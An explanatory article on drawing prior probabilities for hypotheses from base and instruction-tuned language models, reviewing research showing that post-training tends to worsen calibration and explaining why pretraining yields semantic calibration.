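# Base and instruction-tuned language models as sources of prior probabilities for hypotheses

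## What it means to take a prior from a language model

A language model is a neural network that takes a text and assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Its training text includes a lot of writing about how the world works and which explanations have held up, so researchers have tried to use its probabilities as a prior, meaning the probability of a hypothesis before considering a particular body of evidence.

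The prior depends on which model it comes from. Developers first train a base model only to predict text. They then train it further to follow instructions and act as an assistant, which produces an instruction-tuned model (or tuned model), such as a chatbot. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) summarizes the usual finding that, on multiple-choice questions, a base model's probabilities match fairly well how often it is right, and the further training spoils this match even when it makes the answers more accurate.

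### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Suppose the bees in a valley are dying. On theory A a pesticide is killing them, and on theory B a parasite is. A survey then finds the parasite in most of the dead hives. The probability of that finding, on the assumption that a theory is true, is the theory's likelihood. Say the finding is ten times as probable under B as under A. Bayes's rule gives the posterior, the probability of each theory once the survey is in:

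posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

A starts at 0.60 and B at 0.40. Multiplying B's share by 10 and leaving A's unchanged gives 4 for B and 0.6 for A. Rescaling the two to sum to 1 puts B at 4/4.6, or about 0.87.

If A instead starts at 0.98 and B at 0.02, the same survey result gives B a weight of 0.2 against 0.98 for A, so B's probability rises only to 0.17. For B to reach 0.87 from this prior, the result would have to be about 327 times as probable under B as under A.

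A confident prior can be justified. If 0.98 was the right prior for the pesticide theory, then 0.17 is the right posterior for the parasite theory, even after a survey that favors it 10 to 1. But if the prior should have been 0.60, everyone who uses 0.98 will keep discounting good evidence without any sign that something is wrong.

*LMPriors* (Choi, Cundy and colleagues, 2022) uses a language model as a source of priors for deciding which of two variables causes the other, such as inflation and wages. The model saw only the names and descriptions of the variables, and the log of its odds for one direction over the other served as the log prior odds. A separate program computed the log of the likelihood ratio from the data. Adding the two numbers gives the log of the posterior odds. The paper refers to "pre-trained" models, but the model it used was davinci-instruct-beta, a version of GPT-3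 that OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more ambitious AI system that would generate theories and weigh them by probability.

### Three ways to read a probability from a model

One way is to score the text of the hypothesis. The model gives each token a probability in light of the tokens before it, and the product is the probability of the whole answer *y* after the prompt *x*:

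p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_T | x, y₁ … y_T₋₁)

An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5 gets a score of 0.10, the product of the three. Longer answers tend to get smaller products, so researchers often take the T-th root of the product for an answer of T tokens (0.46 here) before comparing answers. To get a prior over the two bee theories, they score both and rescale the scores to sum to 1. Scores also depend on wording, so two phrasings of the same theory can get different priors.

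Scoring a theory's text measures how likely that text is to come next, so a false theory that people often repeat may well score higher than a true one they rarely mention. One can instead ask the model whether the theory is true and score the words "yes" and "no". This comes closer to measuring how probable the theory is, but it is still a prediction about text.

Another way is to ask the model an open question many times, group the answers by meaning and count them. If 30 out of 100 answers name the parasite as the cause, its prior is 0.30. Counting is imprecise for low probabilities, which is where the problem arose in the bee example. A theory that makes up 2% of a model's answers will be missing from about 13% of batches of 100. It then gets a prior of zero, which no evidence can change. This is worse if post-training has narrowed the range of answers, a fault known as mode collapse.

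One can also ask the model for a number, which the literature calls verbalized confidence. For example, *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) has models return a true-or-false verdict with a confidence from 0 to 100. Asking this way works with any chatbot. It works less well with a base model, which continues text and does not reliably follow a bare instruction, so researchers usually begin the prompt with a few worked examples.

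Different ways of reading a probability from a language model can give different results. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that a model's token probabilities can match its accuracy when the probabilities it states do not, or vice versa. The title of *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports another such mismatch. A claim about "the model's probability" for a theory therefore means little unless the reader knows how that probability was obtained.

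### The stages of training and what each leaves behind

Developers save a model's weights at points during training, and each saved set is called a checkpoint. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the whole training sequence for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Pretraining, the first and largest stage, uses up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic PDFs, code and other text. Mid-training continues the same next-token prediction on 100 billion tokens of more carefully chosen material, much of it math, code and question answering. A third stage uses another 50 or 100 billion tokens to train the model to handle long documents. The institute releases the resulting checkpoint as the base model.

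Everything after that is post-training. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to predict the tokens of example answers to instructions. Preference training comes next. Olmo 3 uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which takes pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. An older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), trains a separate model of people's preferences, then trains the language model to produce outputs that score well under it. The last stage is reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as math problems, where a program can decide whether the model earns the reward. SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning each produce a checkpoint.

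Some developers depart from this order. According to *Represented but misread* (2026), the developers of the Swiss model Apertus 1.5 ran reinforcement learning before DPO and added a final alignment stage, while one line of Olmo 3 models went straight from the base checkpoint to reinforcement learning, skipping SFT. So "the tuned model" may mean any of several things, and comparing only the first and last checkpoints can't show which stage changed the probabilities.

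### What counts as a base model in 2026

*Position* (2025), a critique of how researchers test base models, gives the standard definition of a base model as one that has had pretraining but no post-training, and whose mid-training, if any, used unlabeled text. Recent models do not fit this definition well.

The mid-training mix for Olmo 3 is the best-documented case. According to Ettinger and colleagues, about 6.1% of it is instruction data and another 8.3% is "thinking traces", written-out reasoning of the kind a tuned model produces before it answers. A further 13.9% is synthetic questions and answers, including Reddit threads that GPT-4o mini, itself a tuned model, rewrote as multiple-choice items. The team did remove the special markers that separate turns in a chat. The instructions and traces make up only about 14 billion of the roughly 6 trillion tokens in all of pretraining, or about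 a quarter of one percent, but the team put them near the end specifically to prepare the model for post-training.

NVIDIA's *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, 2026) describes a mid-training stage of up to 500 billion tokens. Records of AI agents at work, already in the chat format of the finished assistant, make up 10–15% of the mix. NVIDIA keeps the share low because too much SFT-like data can make later reinforcement learning less effective. Singhal and colleagues also write that frontier models now generally have a mid-training stage, and that little has been published about how developers build it. So for most strong models, outsiders can't tell how much assistant training the "base" checkpoint has had.

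At least one developer, Arcee AI, has responded to this by releasing two base models from a single training run of Trinity Large, its 400-billion-parameter model. The ordinary base model was trained on the full 17 trillion tokens. The other, TrueBase, is a snapshot taken at 10 trillion tokens, before any instruction data was added and before the final lowering of the learning rate. VentureBeat's coverage of the release said that instruction data typically enters in the later phases of pretraining. TrueBase avoids that data but has 7 trillion fewer tokens of training.

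Leaving out instruction data may not be enough to keep chatbot output out of a base model's training data, since ordinary web text now contains a good deal of it. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) preferred OpenAI's davinci-002 as a relatively "clean" base model because newer ones like Llama or Mistral may have been trained on other models' text. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page listed September 28, 2026 as the shutdown date for davinci-002 and recommended tuned models as replacements.

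### Which checkpoints and probabilities outsiders can get

Checkpoints from different training stages are fairly easy to get for open models. Olmo 3 comes with all its intermediate checkpoints. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) and the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) also describe stage-by-stage releases, and Instella's includes the checkpoint from before mid-training, which suits anyone who wants a strictly pretrained model. *Coopshift* (2026) compares 21 checkpoints, a base, an SFT and a later "aligned" one from each of seven lineages, all small, with at most roughly 8 billion parameters.

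Larger base models are also available, including those of Llama 3 70B, DeepSeek V3.1 and Kimi K2. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026) tested these three on grade-school math, allowing 20 attempts per problem, and each did slightly better than its tuned version (97.9% against 95.8% for Kimi K2). Qwen 3 32B has no released base model, as Ettinger and colleagues note, and Microsoft withheld Phi-4's base model over safety concerns, according to *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025).

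Token probabilities are much harder to get from closed models. *Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents* (2026) reports that Anthropic has never exposed them, Google disabled them with Gemini 3, and OpenAI withdrew them from its reasoning endpoints. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026) reports that requesting them from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra returned an error. Hsiao could still get them from GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, but OpenAI will shut down the first two on January 14, 2027.

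The remaining options are repeated sampling and a direct question, which *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) also recommends as fallbacks for closed models. Both require using a tuned model, because none of the three companies offers the base model under its current flagship. Priors are therefore hardest to obtain from the models that contain the most information about the theories in question.

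### Calibration and how to score it

A forecaster is calibrated if 70% of the claims it assigns a probability of 70% turn out to be true, and the same holds for every other probability it uses. A model that answers 100 questions with 90% confidence in each answer and gets 70 right is overconfident by 20 percentage points.

Expected calibration error (ECE) extends this to answers of varying confidence. It is the average gap across bins of answers with similar confidence, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. If the same model gives another 100 answers at 60% confidence and gets 60 right, that bin has no gap, and the ECE over all 200 answers is 0.10.

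The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the answer is right, 0 if wrong), so it needs no bins. In the first hundred answers, where the model said 90% each time, the 70 right answers contribute 0.01 each and the 30 wrong ones 0.81 each, for a score of 0.25. Lower is better, and always saying 50% also scores 0.25, so the model's overconfidence cancelled the benefit of being right 70% of the time. If the model had said 70% each time, it would have scored 0.21.

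*Jev-as-a-Judge* tested a model, Jev, that outputs only the probability that a source supports a claim. On 495 claims, Jev had a Brier score of 0.153. Its ECE was 0.099 with ten bins and 0.107 with fifteen, so ECE depends partly on the choice of bins.

A forecaster can be well calibrated without being useful. If 70 of 100 answers are right, a forecaster who gives every answer a probability of 70% has an ECE of zero but can't tell right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a second forecaster gives 85% to 80 of the answers, of which 68 are right, and 10% to the other 20, of which 2 are right. This forecaster's ECE is also zero, but the probabilities help separate right answers from wrong ones, and the Brier score is better (0.12, compared with 0.21 for the first forecaster). Similarly, giving 0.50 to each side of every two-way dispute between theories is perfectly calibrated if one side of each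 is right, but then any reason to favor one theory over the other has to come from the evidence.

Developers seldom report how well calibrated their models are. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Olmo 3, and found dozens of benchmarks but no calibration results.

### Rival theories have no answer key

All of these scores require known correct answers. That makes them easy to compute for an exam but impossible for two theories that scientists still dispute, which is where a prior would be worth having. A single 0.98 for one theory also can't be called calibrated or uncalibrated, because calibration is a property of a set of forecasts. One could record a model's priors and score them once the disputes are settled, but that may take decades, and few people will still care about the priors of a model that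 old.

Researchers measure calibration on questions with known answers and assume that it carries over to questions without them, but there are decent reasons to doubt this. An exam question has a short list of options that includes the right one, and the training text often contains the answer or something close to it. With rival theories, the true one may not be on the list, and the training text contains the argument between them, with at best some indication of which side has more supporters. Even for open-ended questions with known answers, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider it unsettled how to define confidence or correctness when many different replies would be acceptable. The nearest substitutes for an answer key are questions whose answers exist but can't have been in the training text, such as what an unpublished experiment found or what rule an experimenter has just made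 up.

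## Multiple-choice exams before and after post-training

Much of the evidence that post-training worsens calibration comes from multiple-choice exams, because they make it easy to measure. Each option has a letter, so a researcher can read the model's probability for each letter without having to judge whether differently worded answers mean the same thing. Researchers can also compare a base model directly with the chatbot made from it by giving both the same exam.

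### Anthropic's tests in 2022

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested four of Anthropic's base models, the largest with 52 billion parameters. Each prompt contained a question, lettered options and the word "Answer", and the researchers took the model's probability for each letter as its confidence in that option. Many of the questions came from MMLU, a benchmark of four-option questions in 57 subjects. Others came from TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions; BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks by many contributors; and tests of logic and reading comprehension.

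The largest model's probabilities matched its accuracy closely, even on the logic test, which was hard for the models. Calibration improved with model size, and improved further with five worked examples at the start of the prompt. Kadavath and colleagues saw no noticeable relation between a model's accuracy and its calibration across the BIG-bench tasks. This is encouraging for anyone who wants priors, since it means that a model can have low accuracy on a subject and still give probabilities that reflect this.

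The same paper briefly tests models that Anthropic had trained further with RLHF to be helpful and harmless. Their calibration looked very poor. This did not surprise Kadavath and colleagues, because reinforcement learning tends to concentrate a model's predictions on the behavior that earns the most reward. Raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed the calibration on three evaluations.

A temperature of T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose a model gives 0.98 to one option and splits the remaining 0.02 evenly among the other three. At a temperature of 2.5, the first option drops to 0.71 and the others rise to about 0.10 each. The options stay in the same order, so the model's top answer and its accuracy don't change.

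This temperature can change a prior substantially. In the bee example, it lowers the prior for the pesticide theory from 0.98 to 0.83, and the survey then raises the probability of the parasite theory to 0.68 instead of 0.17. The same temperature worked on three evaluations, which suggests that RLHF had mostly sharpened the base model's probabilities without changing their order.

Kadavath and colleagues called this a quick experiment and warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that no temperature can correct. Choosing the temperature is also difficult. In *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting*, He, Cui and colleagues (2023) tried a temperature of 2.5 on Llama-2-Chat 70B, a tuned model from Meta. This setting was a strong baseline, but the best temperature differed widely from task to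 task. Finding the best one requires an answer key. Disputes between theories have none, so anyone using the model to judge them would have to use a temperature fitted to an exam, which may be quite wrong.

### GPT-4 before and after

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) made the same contrast famous with two plots, one for the pretrained model and one for the post-trained model. OpenAI sorted each model's probabilities for the options A, B, C and D on a subset of MMLU into bins, then plotted the share of options in each bin that were correct. The expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.007, which is nearly perfect, in the pretrained model to 0.074 in the post-trained model.

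Counting all four options of every question, as the plots do, lowers the ECE. A model that was completely certain of every answer and right 85% of the time would give the option it picked a probability 15 points too high and each of the other three a probability 5 points too low on average. Its ECE would be the average of those four gaps, 0.075. GPT-4's base model had a similar accuracy on MMLU, 86.4%. So if OpenAI computed the ECE over the same options as the plots, the post-trained model's ECE of 0.074 is about as large as complete certainty would produce.

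The report also found that the base and RLHF models did equally well, on average, on the multiple-choice questions in its professional and academic exams. On those questions, at least, post-training gave no gain in accuracy that could justify greater confidence.

OpenAI disclosed little that would help explain the change. It withheld the model's size, architecture and training compute, as well as how it built the dataset and trained the model, beyond saying that it used RLHF. The label on the second plot is "ppo", for proximal policy optimization, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. OpenAI didn't include a plot for a checkpoint between the two, so readers can't tell whether reinforcement learning or an earlier step caused the change. The caption omits the number of questions in the subset and how OpenAI chose them.

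Later OpenAI models have been very confident on the same benchmark. According to *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025), GPT-4o gave a confidence of 1.0 on 22.7% of MMLU questions, and the smaller GPT-4o mini did so on 45.7%. Under Bayes' rule, evidence cannot change a prior of 1.0 or 0.

A chatbot's high confidence can still be informative. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) tested GPT-4 on practice material for the US medical licensing exam. Answers that GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time, compared with only 55% for GPT-3.5 answers with a similar probability. Overconfidence varies a lot between models and exams.

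### Which stage does the damage

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, looked at the steps missing from the GPT-4 report. They measured the calibration of LLaMA-7B, an early open base model, as they turned it into an assistant. For instruction tuning, they used equal-sized samples from the Alpaca dataset, which an OpenAI model generated from 175 human-written tasks, and the OpenAssistant dataset, which volunteers wrote.

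Instruction tuning generally made calibration worse, both on MMLU and on two tests of text prediction. Training on Alpaca worsened it more than training on OpenAssistant, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to the similarity of Alpaca's examples. After one pass through the OpenAssistant data, the model was better calibrated on MMLU than the base model, perhaps because it had become better at following the instructions. Further passes quickly made its calibration worse.

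Reinforcement learning on top of the Alpaca-tuned model did no significant further harm, even after three passes. This suggests that RLHF may not be responsible for the harm, but one small model is too little evidence to conclude that.

The model's calibration had already worsened before reinforcement learning began. Zhu and colleagues used LoRA for the reinforcement learning, a method that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones, and their instruction-tuning tests showed that LoRA protects calibration. GPT-4, rather than people, ranked the answers used to train the reward model.

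In other experiments, preference training harmed calibration. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compares three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, one with SFT, and one with SFT followed by DPO. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) also attributes miscalibration to preference training, and describes the problem as universal across models.

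He and colleagues found that SFT and preference training both hurt calibration. They compared Llama base models of 7 to 70 billion parameters with their tuned versions on seven tasks, and the tuned version had the higher ECE at every size. In the 7B models, each stage raised confidence, whether or not accuracy also rose. The studies may disagree about SFT because they used different data and amounts of training. Zhu and colleagues found that the harm grew with each pass through a small dataset, so less SFT could well leave calibration almost intact.

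He and colleagues also offer an explanation of what goes wrong. A model that faces a multiple-choice question is uncertain about two things: which answer is right, and what form its reply should take. They write the probability of a reply *y* to a question *x* as a product, where *F* is the form of the reply:

p(y | x) = p(y | x, F) × p(F | x)

If a base model has a 40% chance of starting its reply with an answer letter, and B gets 70% of that, its probability for B is 0.28. The model then looks underconfident even if 70% is exactly right. Worked examples in the prompt fix this by showing the model that a letter should come next. He et al. found that base models were underconfident without examples and well calibrated with five. The examples made little difference to the overconfidence of tuned models.

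Ideally, post-training would teach a model the form of a reply without changing its uncertainty about the answer. To test whether this is possible, He and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter Llama model to judge whether two questions were duplicates and reply in the form "(A)". In one version, only the opening bracket counted towards the training loss, so the model learned the form of the reply but nothing about which letter to choose. In the second, only the letter counted, and in the third, both did. On MMLU, the model trained only on the bracket stayed about as well calibrated as the base model given examples, while the other two became overconfident.

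This makes sense because each training example has one correct letter, so the model can always lower its loss by moving that letter's probability closer to 1. It then still puts a probability near 1 on one letter in an exam where it is less often right. He et al. present the bracket method as a proof of concept, since open-ended answers don't divide as cleanly into form and content. Later fixes, such as the one in *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026), instead use the base model to correct the tuned model after training.

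### Asking for the number in words

In 2023, Katherine Tian and colleagues proposed prompting tuned models for a numerical confidence instead of using their token probabilities. They tested several RLHF models, including ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude, on three sets of factual questions. The confidence figures in the models' responses were usually better calibrated than the token probabilities, often reducing the ECE by about half.

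If this holds generally, RLHF leaves some information about uncertainty in the model that its token probabilities no longer reflect. But Tian and colleagues compared ways to get a probability out of a tuned model, so a stated number can be better than the tuned model's token probabilities and still be worse than what the base model would have given.

### Six open models in 2026

In most comparisons of base and tuned models, the tuned model has different weights and also gets its question in a chat format, with special markers that separate the user's turn from the assistant's. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, separated these two differences. They took six open models, two each from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, and tested each on MMLU in three ways: the base model, the tuned model with the same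 plain prompt as the base model, and the tuned model in its chat format. Each time, they read the probabilities of the four answer letters.

The results for four of the six models were as follows.

| Model | Version | Accuracy (%) | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | Base | 74.0 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| | Tuned, plain prompt | 78.6 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| | Tuned, chat format | 79.3 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
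| Qwen3 4B | Base | 67.7 | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| | Tuned, plain prompt | 69.8 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| | Tuned, chat format | 73.0 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3 30B | Base | 81.4 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| | Tuned, plain prompt | 82.1 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| | Tuned, chat format | 83.2 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | Base | 49.5 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| | Tuned, plain prompt | 57.0 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| | Tuned, chat format | 58.1 | 0.42 | 0.42 |

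Averaged over all six models, tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points and ECE by 0.131. The chat format added another 1.1 points of accuracy and 0.027 of ECE. The change in the weights therefore accounts for more than four-fifths of the lost calibration, so removing the chat markers alone doesn't restore the base model's probabilities.

The Brier score, which rewards accuracy as well as calibration, got worse for all six models. The tuned models answered more questions correctly, but their probabilities were less useful. The most extreme case was Gemma 3 4B, which in its chat format was right 58% of the time with an ECE of 0.42, as one would expect from a model that gives nearly every answer it chooses a probability close to 1. Giving each of those answers a 58% chance instead would have produced a much better Brier score, 0.24.

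The reported scores fit an ECE over the chosen answers alone, although the paper describes one over all four options, as in the GPT-4 plots. Over all four options, a model that was certain of every answer and right 58% of the time would score only 0.21. Comparing the reported scores with GPT-4's 0.074 therefore requires roughly doubling GPT-4's figure.

The loss of calibration also varies widely between models. ECE rose by only 0.05 between the base model and the chat format for Llama 3.1 70B, but by 0.36 for Gemma 3 4B. The tuned Llama was about as well calibrated as the base version of Gemma 3 27B, which had an ECE of 0.10. The larger model in each family lost less calibration than the smaller one, but the families also differ, presumably because their developers trained them differently. On average, it is fair to say that base models are calibrated and tuned models are not, but this is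 a poor guide to any particular model.

### Answers presented as the model's own

The chat format did only a little harm in that test, but it has another effect. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also showed tuned models a question with an answer and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. The same answer appeared sometimes in the assistant's turn, as if the model had just given it, and sometimes in the user's turn.

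They measured confidence in three ways. In the first, the model judged whether the answer was true, and the probability of the word "true" was its confidence. In the second, it gave a percentage. In the third, it chose from seven phrases between "very low" and "very high", which the researchers converted to numbers from 0 to 1. On MMLU, confidence was on average 16, 18 and 27 percentage points higher, respectively, for answers in the assistant's turn, and ECE was higher by 0.10, 0.18 and 0.26.

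The models were more confident in both right and wrong answers. Sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with the user, should have had the opposite effect and favored the answers in the user's turn. The pattern held on grade-school math, TruthfulQA and a version of MMLU without listed options. GPT-5.2 showed it too, with gaps of 8, 11 and 22 points.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues interpret this as a kind of self-consistency, in which the model treats having given an answer as a sign that the answer is good. But on MMLU, the researchers put each of the four options into the assistant's turn, so the model had not chosen most of these answers itself. The effect depended on whether the transcript attributed the answer to the assistant. Kadavath and colleagues had pointed out in 2022 that their models had no way to tell their own tokens from someone else's, and the chat format supplies this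 information.

The two prompts also differed slightly in wording, so the position of the answer may not explain the whole gap. In the percentage version, for example, one asked about "your answer" and the other about "the answer".

An easy remedy is to put the answer in the user's turn before asking about it. When models expressed confidence in phrases, this cut the average ECE from 0.50 to 0.24, below the base models' 0.34. When they gave percentages, it cut the average from 0.61 to 0.43, still slightly above the base models' 0.39. Someone who wants a chatbot's prior for a theory should therefore avoid asking how sure it is after it has argued for the theory.

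In the same experiment, only one of the four options could be right, so the model's confidence in them should have added up to 100%. The average total was between about 198% and 315% for answers in the assistant's turn, depending on the method, and between 135% and 243% for answers in the user's turn. A chatbot asked separately about the two bee theories might well give 90% to the pesticide and 80% to the parasite. One can rescale these to 53% and 47%, but the result depends on which theories one asks about.

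### Why the two results on stated confidence differ

These results seem to count against the advice to ask models for a number. Tuned models in the chat format had an average ECE of 0.61 when they gave percentages, compared with 0.22 for their letter probabilities in the earlier test. Tian and colleagues had found that stated numbers worked better.

Both findings could be right, because the studies had different designs. Tian and colleagues asked models about the answers they had given, while Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked about all four options in turn. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time and always gives 90% as its confidence. Its ECE would be 0.10 on its own answers but 0.65 on all four options, because only 25% of the options are correct. So the 0.61 mostly measures how badly the models reject wrong answers, and it isn't comparable with the 0.22.

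The two studies also obtained the number differently. Tian and colleagues used the number the model wrote. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues scored every percentage from 0 to 100 as a possible reply, corrected for the model's general preference for some replies over others, and took the one that scored highest. Tian and colleagues tested large commercial chatbots from 2023, while Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested open models of 4 to 70 billion parameters.

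The 2026 paper adds a comparison with base models, which did better on average with all three methods. They were still poor at giving percentages, with an average ECE of 0.39. When the researchers instead read the probability of the word "true", the average fell to 0.10, compared with 0.29 for tuned models in the chat format. If a base model is available, it is therefore better to use its token probabilities, because it loses most of its advantage when asked to write down a number.

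The test with all four options is arguably more relevant to priors. Someone weighing rival theories, most of which will be false, needs a probability for each, including those the model would not have proposed.

### From four options to open-ended theories

The exams show that post-training can make a model much more confident about the same questions without making it much more accurate. When a chatbot gives a theory a probability of 0.98, part of that confidence may well come from its post-training rather than from anything about the theory. We can't tell from the exams how large that part is, because it varies so much between models and tasks.

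Multiple-choice results are weaker evidence about whether a base model's prior for a theory would be any good. Kadavath and colleagues considered it crucial to show the model the options before it chooses. Otherwise, it splits probability between "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president", although they are the same answer. This problem is much worse for theories. "Pesticides", "crop spraying" and the name of a particular chemical could all express the pesticide theory, and a model that splits its probability among them may seem to favor the parasite theory.

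A model answering a multiple-choice question can also assume that one of the options is right. Kadavath and colleagues removed this guarantee by replacing the last option of each MMLU question with "none of the above". Accuracy fell sharply and calibration got much worse, because even the 52-billion-parameter model chose the new option too rarely. Twenty worked examples didn't help. These were base models, so post-training didn't cause the failure.

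Neglecting "none of the above" matters whenever the true theory is missing from the list. Suppose there is a 30% chance that something other than a pesticide or a parasite is killing the bees. Priors of 0.60 and 0.40 should then be 0.42 and 0.28, with 0.30 left for the unknown cause. A model that leaves too little for that cause will be too confident in both known theories, even if the ratio between them is right.

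Researchers can avoid giving the model a list of options by asking whether each answer is true or false. Kadavath and colleagues found their largest model quite well calibrated in this format, except at probabilities near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident. But they had paired each correct answer with one incorrect answer, so exactly half of the proposed answers were true. The share of proposed scientific theories that are true is unknown, but it is probably much less than half.

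## Open-ended questions and why pretraining produces calibration

Judging theories is more like answering open-ended questions than taking a multiple-choice exam, because nobody supplies a list of options. It is less obvious that a base model should be calibrated on open-ended questions. Pretraining teaches the model to predict the next token, and the probability of a first word like "The" or "It's" has little to do with whether the answer is right.

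In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues at Apple found that base models are well calibrated on open-ended questions if one measures their confidence in an answer's meaning, regardless of its wording. They also proposed an explanation and proved part of it.

### Grouping answers by meaning

A model asked for the capital of France might answer "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". Nakkiran and colleagues count these as one answer. They sample 50 answers to each question at a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. They use a second language model, Qwen3-14B-Instruct, to reduce each answer to its core and identify which cores mean the same thing, so that "Seattle" and "Seattle, WA" are grouped together. For most math problems, a program extracts the final answers and compares them.

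The model's semantic confidence is the share of answers in the largest group. If 35 of the 50 answers are Paris, 10 are Lyon and 5 are Marseille, the semantic confidence is 70%. A model is semantically calibrated if this share matches how often the largest group is right. Fifty samples give a rough estimate for a single question, since a true share of 70% can easily come out between 57% and 83%.

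This definition covers only the largest group, so a model could meet it perfectly and still divide the other 30% badly. Nakkiran and colleagues don't expect calibration over all the groups to hold in general, because with many possible answers it is too hard for a model to learn and for researchers to measure. This is a serious gap for anyone who wants a prior, since evidence often favors a theory that started in second or third place. A base model's 0.60 for the pesticide theory might be reliable even if its split of the remaining 0.40 between parasites and, say, a cold winter is not.

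### The link between calibration and loss

Pretraining minimizes cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual text. Suppose a model has a semantic confidence of 70% on some set of questions, but its largest group is right on only 60% of them. Part of its loss depends on whether the right answer falls in the largest group, and that part averages

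−0.6 × ln 0.7 − 0.4 × ln 0.3 = 0.696

If the model lowered its confidence on these questions to 60%, this would become

−0.6 × ln 0.6 − 0.4 × ln 0.4 = 0.673

The model would make this change by multiplying the probability of every answer in the largest group by 0.64, then rescaling all the probabilities to sum to 1. This would preserve the ratio between the probabilities of "Paris" and "It's Paris", and the ratios among the answers outside the group, so the rest of the loss would stay the same.

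Nakkiran and colleagues prove that the model is perfectly calibrated on a set of questions if and only if no rule of a certain type can lower its average loss on them. Each rule of this type raises or lowers the probability of the whole largest group by a factor that depends on the model's confidence on the question. For example, a rule might cut the group's probability when confidence is 70% and raise it when confidence is 90%.

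The proof is short. Let *c* be the confidence, *a* the accuracy and *t* the logarithm of the factor. Applying the factor changes the average loss by

ln(1 − c + c × eᵗ) − a × t

At *t* = 0, where the model is unchanged, the slope of this curve is *c* − *a*. If confidence and accuracy differ, a small change in *t* in the right direction lowers the loss. If they are equal, the slope is zero, and the loss is already at its minimum because the curve bends upward everywhere. In the example, the slope at *t* = 0 is 0.1 and the minimum is at *t* = −0.44, which corresponds to the factor of 0.64.

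Fixing a miscalibrated model reduces the loss only slightly. In the example, an error of 10 percentage points adds 0.023 to the loss. The added loss shrinks with the square of the error, so an error of 2 points adds only about 0.001. Pretraining should therefore remove large calibration errors more reliably than small ones.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) contains a simpler version of the argument. If multiplying the probabilities of all answers above one fixed probability threshold by a common factor could lower the loss, the model would not be at a local minimum, and further training should improve it. Since this argument uses only one threshold, it rules out fewer kinds of miscalibration than the theorem does.

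### What is proved and what is conjectured

The theorem holds for any model and any way of grouping answers, so it can't by itself show that a real language model is calibrated. Nakkiran and colleagues need two more steps to show that, and they have only partly proved them.

One assumption is that if a model could easily learn a reweighting that lowers its loss, training should already have found it. This is plausible, and much weaker than assuming that the model is the best possible one. It also fits how developers monitor the loss on text that the model has not trained on and stop training before that loss starts to rise. Developers of image classifiers often train past that point because they care mainly about accuracy, and Nakkiran and colleagues think this is why some classifiers are badly overconfident.

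The other step concerns which reweightings are easy to learn. A language model writes one token at a time, so it has to start reweighting its answers at the first token. Suppose 70% of a model's answers blame a pesticide for the dead bees, and it would do better at 60%. An answer that starts with "Pesticides" is certain to blame a pesticide, so the model should multiply the probability of that first token by 0.86. An answer that starts with "Mites" is certain not to, so the model should raise that token's probability by a third. "The" could still lead to either kind of answer, and if the chance of a pesticide answer after it is still 70%, the model should leave its probability unchanged.

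To make these adjustments, the model must be able to estimate, at each point, how likely it is to end up giving a pesticide answer. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model with these estimates needs only a small extra circuit to do the reweighting, but they don't prove that training would produce that circuit.

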